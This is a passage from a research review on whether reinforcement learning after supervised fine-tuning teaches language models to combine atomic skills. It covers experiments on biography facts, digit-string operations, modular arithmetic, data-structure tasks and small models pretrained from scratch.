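The amount of SFT on the separate skills also mattered. RL achieved far more after 2,000 steps of SFT than after 1,000, when it achieved little, although the extra steps had raised accuracy before RL only moderately. The benefit peaked at about 3,000 steps, and continuing to 4,000, by which point the model had nearly memorised its training data, neither helped nor hurt. This supports the claim that training on the separate skills prepares a model for RL in ways that its accuracy before RL does not show.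 Long SFT may be harmless only on this task, since Aphale and Liu's coding model got worse during RL after long SFT.

The advantage of atomic-first training also appeared in Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the advantage was about 13 percentage points on unseen relations.

### What RL changed

Cheng and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question to see whether the models could find the right answers before RL if given enough attempts. For the atomic-first model, the gap in pass@k before and after RL remained at 512 attempts on all three tests. For a composite-first model that had 90% of the complementary data in SFT, the gap almost closed. The researchers interpret the lasting gap as evidence that RL gave the atomic-first model a new way to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. In the composite-first model, they say,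 RL only amplified an existing ability.

As with the string functions, a lasting gap is not enough to establish this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show that improvement on the single steps could produce such a gap. In their example, RL raises accuracy on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, which raises success on the whole chain from about 0.24% to 17%. With 512 attempts per problem, the model would still score 29 points higher after RL than before. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by which problems a model can solve in practice.

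However, better single steps are probably not the main explanation for the biography results. When the RL stage used separate-skill questions, accuracy on complementary questions stayed at about 28%. Single steps also had little room to improve on familiar paths, where a model trained only on parametric questions answered 94% of them, and one trained only on contextual questions answered 99%. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a four-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect at the individual steps of building a segment tree, a data structure that merges results from separate branches. RL on those steps did little to help it build whole trees, and accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the trees grew.

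Wang and colleagues found that RL on single steps improved a model's performance on chains of steps in invented algebra problems, but each chain repeated one operation. A complementary question requires the model to switch between recalling facts and using new ones, and practicing each separately may never teach it to switch.

The errors show more directly what the model learned. Cheng and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong both before and after RL and found the first mistake in each answer. Before RL, 86% of the atomic-first model's first mistakes involved a fact in the prompt, and on average they came less than a fifth of the way along the chain. After RL, 70% involved a memorised fact, and the average first mistake came 72% of the way along. The composite-first model changed little. Prompt facts accounted for 90% of its first mistakes before RL and 86% after. So the atomic-first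 model had learned to find what it needed in the prompt, and it now got far enough along the chain to fail on memorised facts instead.

This limits how much of the gain could come from better recall of the biographies. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning* that RL can improve recall even when the model answers single-fact questions without writing out any reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test, rose from 30% to 46%. Before RL, the models could usually produce the same facts if given 256 attempts, so Yang and colleagues conclude that RL made stored facts easier to retrieve. Easier retrieval could well explain some of the gain on the biographies too. But after RL, the atomic-first model still failed most often on memory, which suggests that better use of the prompt explains more of the gain.

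### How strict is the prerequisite?

Cheng and colleagues call separate skills a strict prerequisite because models missing one stayed weak, and models with a similar initial score but no separate training gained almost nothing. The pass@k curves also support this, since only the model trained on the separate skills first showed a lasting gap.

Part of the claim is true by definition. The paper defines complementary reasoning as requiring both recalling and reading, so a model lacking either skill must fail. By that definition, the model that answered 90% of complementary questions on seen paths already had both skills, though it evidently could not use them on unfamiliar relations. The experiment therefore varies whether the model learned the skills in a form that carries over, rather than whether it had them at all.

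The bigger problem is that the "atomic" skills already involve chaining. The parametric and contextual training questions chain two to five facts, just as the complementary ones do, and come with worked answers that show every link. The atomic-first model had therefore seen about 91,000 examples of chaining before RL began, so it did not have to learn chaining during RL, though it still had to learn to switch between remembered facts and facts in the prompt partway through a chain.

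This makes the study a poor test of whether RL can teach composition to a model that knows only single facts. A better test would start with SFT on one-fact questions and use only RL to teach chaining. Kong and colleagues' results with string functions suggest that such a model would do worse, since examples with two or three functions prepared their model for RL better than single-function examples did.

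The atomic-first model also needed little extra data, which supports the same conclusion. As few as 50 to 400 complementary questions improved it noticeably, whether the researchers used RL, ordinary SFT or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Fifty examples seem too few to teach an elaborate new procedure from scratch, so the model was probably already close to doing the task and only needed to be shown that the two sources should be used together.

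With 12,800 questions, about 7% of the complementary data, RL brought the model's average over the three tests to 62%, the same as SFT on the full set. The RL model scored 17 points lower than the SFT model on seen paths but 32 points higher on unseen relations.

The evidence that RL is necessary is weaker than the evidence for teaching the separate skills. When both methods started from the same model and used the same 12,800 questions, more SFT gave the best results on seen paths, while RL was clearly better on unseen relations. An earlier version of the paper concluded that RL is "uniquely necessary" for this sort of generalisation, in line with the slogan of Chu and colleagues (2025) that SFT memorises and RL generalises. Cheng and colleagues note in their conference slides that all the training methods did well on seen and new paths, so RL's advantage is on unseen relations.

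Even there, SFT on a mixture of all three kinds of question reached 43% without RL, compared with 51% for the recipe and 18% for SFT on complementary questions alone. Much of the improvement therefore comes from adding the separate skills to the training data, whichever method follows. Cheng and colleagues accept that a careful mixture lets SFT generalise but consider the setting less realistic. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that SFT on mathematics carried over to other reasoning tasks as well as RL did when both methods used the same number of sampled solutions.

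Some evidence suggests that RL's advantage carries over to real questions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), RL on computer-generated arithmetic problems improved accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of real-world questions that require joining several facts, while SFT on worked solutions to the same kind of problem did not. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a recipe closer to atomic-first training, in which SFT taught the facts of a real specialist field and RL then improved answers to unseen questions that chain four or five of those facts. The reward was also based on the chain of facts, so the model had more guidance than it would get from checking only the final answer.

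*From Atomic to Composite* calls separate skills "a prerequisite" in its conference abstract and "a strict prerequisite" in its revised abstract. The revised wording is stronger, but both abstracts include the claim that RL produces new combinations only after SFT has taught the separate skills.

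## Experiments in which atomic skills were not enough

The models of Yuan et al. and Cheng et al. could already combine skills to some extent before RL began. Two studies from 2026 tested small models without that head start. They taught the models single operations by SFT, showed them no combined examples, and found that RL on combinations usually achieved nothing. In one of the studies, 100 combined examples before RL were enough to make RL work.

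Two further studies used RL to train models on single skills and then tested them on combinations. Their results were also mostly negative, as Yuan et al.'s hypothesis predicts, but they don't test the recipe, which uses RL only on the combinations.

### Two operations on five digits

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reduces the string experiment to two operations. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134 and G then gives 12134. In the other order, G gives 78213 and F then gives 82137. Every test problem lists two to four operations and includes both F and G. A program checks each intermediate string as well as the final one, so a correct final string earns no reward if an intermediate one is wrong.

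Qu used SFT to train several versions of each of three small models. Some versions learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Qu then trained some of each kind for one pass on 100 or 300 worked combinations. Every version went through the same GRPO procedure, with 150 updates and three repeat runs. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 150 held-out combinations, before and after RL.

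| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

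The models that had learned F and G separately could apply either one almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out combination in 64 attempts. Both Qwen models still solved none after RL. This is direct evidence against the claim that atomic skills are enough for RL to teach composition, unless the claim includes a further condition.

Once the models had seen some combinations, RL improved their results both on problems they could already sometimes solve and on problems where success had been too rare to show up. After seeing 100 combinations, Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve 7% of the held-out problems at least once in 64 attempts, and RL raised this to 32%.

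The third row fits poorly with the idea that a model must first master each skill separately. Those models never practised G by itself, and after 300 combinations they still scored 0% or 1% when asked to apply G alone. But they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL built on those. Teaching G separately still helped a great deal. With the same 300 combinations, models that had also learned G separately finished at 87% to 99%, compared with 17% to 40% for those that had not. Qu's experiment therefore supports teaching atomic skills before RL, but it also shows that a model may need some combined examples.

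### Why a score of zero can mislead

Gemma is the exception in the fourth row. It also failed every held-out combination before RL, but solved 48% of them afterward. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

A test of 150 problems would usually miss an ability that rare. If a model can solve 0.3% of problems, a random set of 150 has a 64% chance of containing none of them. A model that scores zero on such a test could still, at 95% confidence, be able to solve up to 2% of problems. RL draws many more samples than the test does, and GRPO gives extra weight to a lone success among failures, so training can reinforce an ability that the test missed.

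A score of zero on held-out problems is evidence that success is rare, but it is a poor basis for predicting that RL will fail. It is better to check by sampling the actual training problems, with the same settings as RL and about as many attempts.

By the end of training, Gemma solved 48% of the problems with one attempt and only 50% with 64 attempts, so it got some problems right nearly every time and the others never. These figures are averages of three runs, which could easily have reached different scores because they started from so few successes.

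### Predicting what RL can do

Qu proposes two measurements to take before RL. The first, full-solution support, is pass@K at the largest K one can afford. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out the separate steps when it does not have to string them together. To measure it, a researcher breaks a verified solution into steps, gives the model the correct intermediate state, tells it which operation to apply, and records how often it succeeds. If the success rates on the m steps are q₁ to qₘ, the coverage of the problem is

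c = min(q₁, …, qₘ)

Qu defines a problem's coverage as the success rate of its least reliable step, because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. A problem whose three steps succeed 95%, 90% and 40% of the time therefore has a coverage of 40%.

These measurements define three regimes. In the amplification regime, both measurements are high and RL mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, so scores should rise more at small k than at large k. A model is composition-limited when it can do the steps but seldom produces a whole solution. Ordinary RL may still work if the model can reach some solutions. If it can't, Qu recommends training on examples that combine the steps, starting with easier problems, or rewarding intermediate steps. A model is acquisition-limited when both measurements are low, and it probably needs mid-training or SFT on the missing skills.

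A model may also solve problems while failing on the steps they supposedly require, which is a sign of bad measurement. The model may be using a different method or a memorised answer, or the tests of single steps may be faulty.

The minimum does not depend on the number of steps, so a model that is 90% accurate on every step has the same coverage on a two-step problem as on a ten-step one, although it would fail the longer one far more often. The minimum also tends to be too low when the measurements are noisy, and it depends on how finely one divides the solution. Qu recommends reporting average success rates as well.

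To locate the difficulty more closely, Qu suggests a handoff curve, H(t), which measures how often the model completes a solution when given the first t steps of a correct one. H(0) is the model's unaided success rate. A gap between H(t) and H(0) suggests that the model has trouble assembling the solution itself only if the gap is larger than its accuracy on single steps would predict. Some gap is inevitable because less work remains. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on each of ten independent steps would rise from 35% unaided to 59% after being given five steps, even if it had no special difficulty with composition.

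Qu also specifies that the reference solutions should come from people, programs or other models, never from the RL-trained model, and that researchers should fix the thresholds between regimes before seeing the RL results. Researchers don't yet have a principled way to choose those thresholds.

In the experiment, support predicted gains better than coverage did. The two Qwen models taught F and G separately had perfect coverage and gained nothing, while models with coverage near zero gained 17 to 39 points after 300 combinations. Qu accepts that the results do not show that coverage adds any predictive value beyond support. This is partly because the single-step test failed to detect a skill the models were using inside longer solutions. Such mistakes would be harder to notice on real mathematics or code, where several valid solutions may break into different steps.

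### Chains of arithmetic problems

*Select and Improve*, the second study to teach single skills by SFT, used disguised arithmetic. The numbers 0 to 10 appear as arbitrary symbols, all sums and products are modulo 11, and each prompt contains a new key to the symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

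A composed problem combines several of these. In the key for one published example, e0 means 1, e1 means 0 and e4 means 5. In part 1, an unknown number multiplied by e4 gives e4, so the unknown is 1, or e0. In part 2, adding this answer to a second unknown gives e0, so the second unknown is 0, or e1. The arithmetic is trivial, but the model has to use the answer from one part in the next.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on evaluation and inversion problems of two to five steps. They also trained one version on composed problems with two parts, each a single operation long. They then trained both versions with RL on composed problems of three to five parts. The version fine-tuned without two-part problems did not improve at all. The other improved substantially, even though the RL problems had more parts than the composed problems from its fine-tuning, and some of those parts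 were longer.

The researchers say that this result is in tension with Yuan et al.'s, and conclude that RL strengthens composition but doesn't teach it from scratch. Their data fit that reading, but the two versions differed in more than exposure to composition. Among the fine-tuning examples, only the two-part ones contained one-step problems or used the format in which a later part refers back to an earlier answer. A model trained for 20 passes on self-contained problems might well have failed because of that format alone. The finding bears on the claim that RL teaches a model to combine skills, but not on whether atomic skills are necessary, because both versions had them.

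### Choosing a strategy without inventing one

*Select and Improve* also tested whether RL would find a new way of solving a problem. Each problem can be solved forwards or backwards. Working forwards means applying the operations in the order given, which is natural for evaluation problems but leaves an equation to solve at the end of an inversion problem. Working backwards means undoing the operations from last to first, which suits inversion problems. The researchers trained one model on forward solutions, another on backward solutions and a third on a random mixture of the two. All three then underwent RL on problems of six to nine steps, longer than any in SFT.

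The model trained on the mixture rose from 47% to 96% on held-out problems of that length. Most of the improvement came from learning which approach suited which kind of problem, which took only about 40 training steps. Neither the forward-only nor the backward-only model discovered the other approach. The forward-only model went from 57% to 58%. The backward-only model rose from 25% to 51%, and all of that gain came on inversion problems, where it went from 39% to 96% by getting better at the approach it already had.

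When the researchers changed the proportion of evaluation problems in RL to 75% or 90%, the share of forward solutions changed to match. The model was adapting its approach to the problems, although an observer who saw only the solutions might have concluded that RL was just amplifying one style of reasoning.

Sun and colleagues found something similar in school and competition mathematics. They used RL to train models on problems that a standard method solves, then tested them on problems in the same area that need a different idea. Accuracy on the test problems mostly stayed near zero, but on one set of matrix problems it fell from 70% to 40%. The training problems for that set involved finding the rank of an ordinary matrix, which row reduction gives. A typical test problem was to find the rank of an n-by-n checkerboard of ones and zeros, where noticing the pattern gives the answer 2 at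 once. Training on the standard method seems to have displaced an approach the model had been using.

Neither study rules out RL producing a new strategy. *Select and Improve* trained a small model for at most 1,000 steps and leaves open whether long training on harder problems would do more. For the two-stage recipe, the results imply that the first stage should include several ways of solving a problem as well as the operations each one uses.

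### RL on the single skills alone

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* has the cleanest comparison between RL on single operations and RL on sequences. Its tasks use common data structures, such as lists, search trees and hash maps. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both kinds of RL started from the same instruction-tuned models, ran for the same number of steps and rewarded only a correct final state. Training problems had a size of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30.

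The researchers distinguish three levels of composition:

| Level | What the model must do | Task | Effect of single-operation RL on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, repeated | Stay correct over many steps | Insertions only | Small gain |
| Several skills in a chain | Also switch between operations | Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or none |
| Branches that merge | Also recall and join earlier results | Building a segment tree | Little, with accuracy soon near zero |

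RL on sequences of operations improved performance on composed problems at all three levels, and it generally did as well on single operations as RL on single operations alone. The second-level result also held for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each sequence contains several operations, so the models trained on sequences got more practice per training step, which could explain part of their advantage. The extra practice can't explain their advantage at the third level, where every model was already almost perfect at the single operations.

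The researchers give a mathematical reason why a model that is good at single steps may still fail at chains of them. They show that its failure rate on a chain is at most C × ε, where ε is its error rate on single-step problems and C measures how much more often particular situations come up in chains than in single-step practice. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T. In the worst case, the failure rate equals this bound. Suppose the task is to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list in order, and the model makes a mistake only on the last insertion. If single-step practice covers all 20 insertions equally, the model scores 95% on it but fails every full chain. In branching tasks, the model must also choose which of several available steps to do next, and single-step practice never presents that choice.

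A pilot on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark, had the same outcome. RL on 300 requests that needed one function call carried over poorly to requests that needed several, while RL on 300 multi-call requests improved performance on both kinds. This is weak evidence about composition, though, because the multi-call requests are for things like the weather in several cities, where no call depends on another's result. The model trained only on single calls may have learned to make one call and stop.

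Much of the study supports the recipe, although these results may look like a limit on it. The instruction-tuned models had already learned insertion and deletion from text, and RL on sequences then taught them to handle longer sequences than they had trained on, which is close to what the recipe prescribes. Models trained with SFT on worked solutions to the same kind of sequences did well at the trained sizes but much worse beyond them. This supports the recipe's claim that RL generalises better, at least to larger problems. However, the worked solutions followed fixed templates, and SFT on more varied ones might have done better.

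The study also tested tasks that need a skill absent from the RL problems. For instance, building a k-d tree requires splitting a set of points along one dimension, which building an ordinary search tree never does. RL on search trees gave the model practice at composing operations but didn't teach it this one, so it helped only slightly, while training directly on k-d trees helped much more.

Sun and colleagues ran the same kind of test in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 500 problems from each of two families, then tested it on problems meant to require skills from both. RL worked well on many of the individual families. On one type of polygon problem, for example, accuracy started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points. But most gains on the combined problems were six points or less, and accuracy did not improve on problems combining common factors with polynomial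 roots.

Two pairs did better, with accuracy rising from 5% to 20% on one and from 30% to 38% on the other. When the researchers replaced one of the two training families with a different one, the gains shrank or disappeared, and when they replaced both, accuracy fell below its starting level. They conclude that RL on separate skills can help with combinations if the skills are closely related. Each combined test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by two to five percentage points, and the smaller differences are weak evidence.

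The two training families also probably did not always cover every skill the combined problem needed. In one combined problem, a circle of radius 4 moves so that its centre is at (t, t²), starting at t = 0, and the model must find when the circle is first tangent to the horizontal axis. This happens when the centre is at height 4, so t² = 4 and t = 2. The training families were geometric constructions with circles and counting where two graphs cross. Neither obviously teaches a model to turn tangency into an equation. A failure here could mean that the model cannot combine the two skills, or that it lacks a third skill that neither family taught.

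Sun and colleagues deliberately kept combined problems out of RL, so their experiment can't show whether RL on them would have worked. It does test the assumption that practice on a known list of skills is enough, and the results in mathematics are evidence against it.

### Does RL only need something to reward?

The simplest way to reconcile these failures with Yuan et al.'s success is to suppose that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, provided the model sometimes produces a complete correct solution. Some condition like this is necessary when only complete answers are rewarded, because a group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no learning signal. It is less clear whether the condition is also sufficient.

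| Experiment | Complete solutions before RL | Result of RL on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan et al., two-layer strings | On many problems, given enough attempts | 64% at two layers |
| Qu, both Qwen models, F and G taught separately | None found | No gain |
| Qu, Gemma, F and G taught separately | On 6 of 2,000 training problems | From 0% to 48% |
| Shin and colleagues, five-function strings | None | No gain |
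| Shin and colleagues, three-function Python programs | Some | 54% |
| Ma and Anand, single functions taught | None in 512 attempts at each of 500 problems | At most 1% within 64 attempts |
| Ma and Anand, 100 composed examples added | On 20% of problems within 64 attempts | 2 points higher at 64 attempts, no higher at 512 |

All rows except the last fit the condition. In the Python experiment, unlike the failures, direct RL on three-function programs worked even though the two-billion-parameter model had been fine-tuned only on single functions. Training it briefly on composed programs before RL brought it to 56% with half as much generated text, so the composed examples reduced compute but weren't essential. The model could probably do without them because its pretraining data included Python.

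The result in Ma and Anand's last row is the main difficulty for the two-stage recipe. After fine-tuning that included 100 two-step grid programs, the model solved about a fifth of the two-step problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO used groups of 64, so it had plenty of correct answers to reward. Yet RL added only two percentage points at 64 attempts, and the gain disappeared at 512. When the researchers started from a model fine-tuned on 250 two-step programs, they detected no gain from RL at any number of attempts. Partial credit for correct pieces of a program did not help, and neither did RL on three-step problems alone. Adding more two-step programs to the fine-tuning data worked better than any of these RL methods.

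Ma and Anand suspect that pretraining explains why their results differ. Their models knew nothing of the grid language before fine-tuning, whereas in other studies RL may have been drawing out a skill that pretraining had partly taught. The kind of problem may also matter. Yuan et al. and Qu tell the model which operations to apply and in what order, so it only has to follow the instructions to the end. In the grid task, the model must infer from three examples which of 119 functions produced the result, and getting better at carrying out a plan doesn't help with that.

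The arithmetic in *Select and Improve* suggests another gap in the condition, since a rewarded answer need not come from a correct solution. Every answer there is one of eleven symbols, so a random guess is right 9% of the time. On the long problems that did not suit their approach, the forward-only and backward-only models scored 11% and 12%, little better than guessing. At that rate, about 60% of groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded answer, yet RL changed neither score. If most of those rewards went to lucky guesses, they reinforced reasoning that would fail on other problems. The same may have happened on the composed chains, where guessing could also earn rewards. Qu's checker inspects every intermediate string, so a guessed final answer is not enough to earn a reward, which may be part of why so few successes were enough for Gemma.

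The success rate before RL also doesn't fully explain how much a model improves, since Cheng and colleagues' models gained very different amounts from similar starting accuracy. Composed examples before RL may therefore both make some successes possible and teach the model a procedure that works on other problems, but the proposed condition covers only the first effect.

It is harder to settle whether models must be taught composition or whether narrow fine-tuning takes it away. In Qu's study and in *Select and Improve*, the models that failed had just been through SFT on only self-contained problems, so the doubt about Yuan et al.'s stage 1 applies to them too. A hundred combined examples might restore an old ability more than teach a new one. In the grid task, the models had less prior ability to restore, and they did have to learn composition from the training examples.

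## Small models pretrained from scratch

Nearly all the models in the experiments so far came from Meta, Google or Alibaba, whose pretraining data outsiders cannot inspect. RL may only have revived abilities that the models already had, and careful fine-tuning cannot rule this out. Researchers who pretrain their own models can leave a kind of problem out of the data entirely, so they know that any later success on it came from later training.

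The drawback is that these models are small, most with between 100 million and 4 billion parameters, and are trained on much less varied text than a commercial model. Researchers' control over the training data also varies. Those who generate every training problem with a program know exactly what the model has been trained on, while those who choose from public datasets know which texts were used but not every skill the texts contain.

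### Word problems built from graphs

The most tightly controlled study is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of only arithmetic word problems. To create each problem, a program generates a graph in which each node is a quantity and the arrows show which other quantities it depends on. It then fills in the numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The same arithmetic can therefore appear in different stories, and the number of operations gives a simple measure of difficulty.

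In one published problem, the model must find how many public high schools Evervale City has. Westhaven has three high schools, three elementary schools and two medical schools, for a total of eight. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, so 16. Evervale has 22 schools in total and two more elementary schools than high schools. If x is its number of high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22 and x = 2. The problem doesn't include the rule that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model has to learn it from other problems. It also includes two numbers about Brightford that aren't needed for the solution.

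The worked solutions define one quantity at a time, so a program can turn a model's solution back into a graph. Zhang and colleagues count a solution as correct only if the final answer is right and every required quantity appears, has the right value and depends on the right earlier quantities. They allow extra steps. This grading rules out the lucky guesses that made the eleven-symbol arithmetic results in *Select and Improve* harder to interpret, but it also rejects valid solutions that take a different route.

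The strict rule applied to testing, while the reward during RL normally depended only on the final answer. In a separate experiment, also rewarding correct steps raised single-attempt accuracy on the longest problems by four to five percentage points.

### The edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on problems with two to ten operations. Given 128 attempts, it solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of operation counts.

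RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. It raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Rewards also rose steadily during RL on problems with 9 to 12 operations, but they soon levelled off on problems with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20.

The researchers call the productive range the model's edge of competence. It consists of problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. Such a range is almost inevitable with GRPO, which learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. The practical advice is to test the model on candidate problems before RL, keep those it solves only occasionally, and repeat the test as the model improves, because problems that were out of reach will move into range. Theorists have also studied mixing easy and hard problems as an alternative.

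On problems with two to ten operations, RL improved accuracy on a single attempt but never improved pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that RL only sharpens abilities that pretraining has already covered. But pass@128 was close to 100% before RL began, so it had almost no room to improve. The result does support Yuan et al.'s complaint that RL has nothing to add on a benchmark the base model can already solve.

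The results on longer problems are good evidence that RL can extend what a model can do, because the researchers know that the model saw no problems with more than ten operations during pretraining. They are weaker evidence that RL can teach composition, because half of the pretraining problems had eight to ten operations. The model had already seen a great many worked examples of combining operations, and RL taught it to continue for more steps.

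A further experiment varied the share of those longer problems in pretraining, while RL always used problems with 11 to 14 operations. When the longer problems made up 20% of the pretraining data, RL raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points, its largest gain. With a larger share, the final model was better but RL added less. With almost none of them in pretraining, rewards hardly rose during RL.

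That last result resembles Qu's finding that models taught only single operations often gained nothing from RL, but it has two possible explanations. A model trained on short problems may lack practice in combining steps, or problems with 11 operations may be too hard for it to ever earn a reward. RL on problems with seven or eight operations, near the limit of what that model could solve, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

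### How much of a new setting must pretraining include?

Zhang and colleagues also used the stories to test whether a model can apply its arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting. For this test, the pretraining data was mostly zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems, all with two operations, the simplest kind in the data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, of every length.

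RL taught the model to solve longer school problems, even ones with 20 operations, when school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent. With 1%, pass@128 was up to 60 points higher. The researchers conclude that pretraining should include simple material from every domain, at a share of about 1%, and that RL can then teach the model to handle complicated cases.

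Two related experiments in the appendix changed the share of school problems in RL, and one of them also changed their length in pretraining.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | RL fails to transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | RL fails to transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
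| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 more than 76 points higher |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

The fourth and fifth rows show that exposure in pretraining was not enough without a reasonable number of school problems in RL.

The last row complicates the advice to rely on simple material. A 0.1% share of school problems was too little when the problems had two operations, even with plenty of school problems in RL, but it was enough when they covered the full range of lengths, even with none in RL. The researchers did not design these two experiments as a comparison, and the model trained on the full range may have learned to solve long school problems before RL. Still, the contrast suggests that a few complete examples can help more than the same quantity of atomic ones, as Kong and colleagues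 also found with string functions.

The experiment doesn't establish 1% as a general rule, because it doesn't show whether the share of problems or their number matters. Here, 1% of 10 billion tokens was 100 million tokens, or half a million two-operation problems if each takes about 200 tokens. A trillion-token corpus would contain as many at a share of 0.01%. The researchers also tested no shares between 0.1% and 1%.

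The model pretrained without school problems had probably never seen the words for schools and teachers, so its internal representations of them would have been close to random when RL began. This condition is more extreme than it may sound, because a model pretrained on web text has seen almost every common word. In this experiment, the atomic skill that pretraining had to supply was mainly the ability to read a new kind of story, since the model had already learned the arithmetic, and how to chain it, from the zoo problems.

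Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the model had invented new reasoning structures by comparing the graphs of its correct school solutions with those of zoo problems. Solutions with up to ten operations mostly matched patterns from the zoo, while longer ones matched less closely. The researchers take this as a sign of new structures, but the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with length, so longer solutions would match less often even if the model built them in the same way.

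### Dividing a budget between mid-training and RL

In the same setting, Zhang and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training, which is training on worked solutions, and RL, which is training with a reward on the model's own attempts. Both stages used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations.

To compare the two, the researchers convert RL into an equivalent number of training tokens. Predicting a token and updating the model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter. In RL, generating the token takes two, running the reference model takes another two and the update takes six, so an RL token costs 10/6, or 5/3, as much. The model writes six answers to each problem, and the researchers allow 2,048 tokens for each answer together with its prompt. One RL problem therefore costs as much as

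5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480 tokens

of mid-training, and a billion tokens of mid-training cost about the same as RL on 49,000 problems. This probably overstates the price of RL, because 2,048 is the maximum length and many solutions would be shorter.

The best way to divide the budget between mid-training and RL depended on the goal. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did better when 80% or all of the budget went to mid-training than when most of it went to RL, and 80% mid-training with 20% RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, putting 80% into RL worked better. According to the abstract page, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

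The description of this comparison is inconsistent. It equates a billion tokens of mid-training with 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems each, but by the paper's own formula those steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens. If RL alone did use about twice the computation, the advantage of mid-training is larger than reported. If the description contains an error instead, the reported figure stands.

The advantage also depends on the budget. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model trained with 80% of the budget on RL had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. At 8.4 billion tokens and above, RL alone had the best pass@128 on these problems, though a combination still gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. A budget of 8.4 billion tokens is nearly as large as this model's entire pretraining budget, and far more than developers usually spend on the later stages. But if mid-training only saves computation,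 it is not a prerequisite for RL in the strict sense that Cheng and colleagues claimed for separate skills.

### One format out of several

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on solutions written in only one way. Ordinary text contains many ways, and RL may improve a model's score just by making it settle on one. Suppose a model writes 30% of its answers as computer code, with 40% accuracy, and the rest in English, with 15% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 22.5%. If RL makes it always write code, its accuracy rises to 40%, even though it has become no better at answering in either code or English.

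Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, showed that much of the early gain from RL can come from a switch like this. They pretrained models with 150 million and one billion parameters on mathematical documents and code, plus up to three sets of worked problems. The solutions are in a simple style of Python in TinyGSM, code with a different layout in OpenMathInstruct1, and English in OpenMathInstruct2. The team could therefore tell from an answer's format which set it resembled. They then ran RL, mostly with the older algorithm PPO, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

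During RL, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets came to produce almost only TinyGSM-style code before it finished its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during this change. By the end of training, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some of the English solutions and prevented that fall, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt. Models pretrained on most of the other mixtures also converged on one format, as did models trained with GRPO, though less smoothly.

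RL usually settled on the format in which the model was most accurate, even if that format was not the most common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. A model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 started with a similar mix and was still more accurate in the TinyGSM format, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. So RL does not reliably find the best of the approaches a model can already use.

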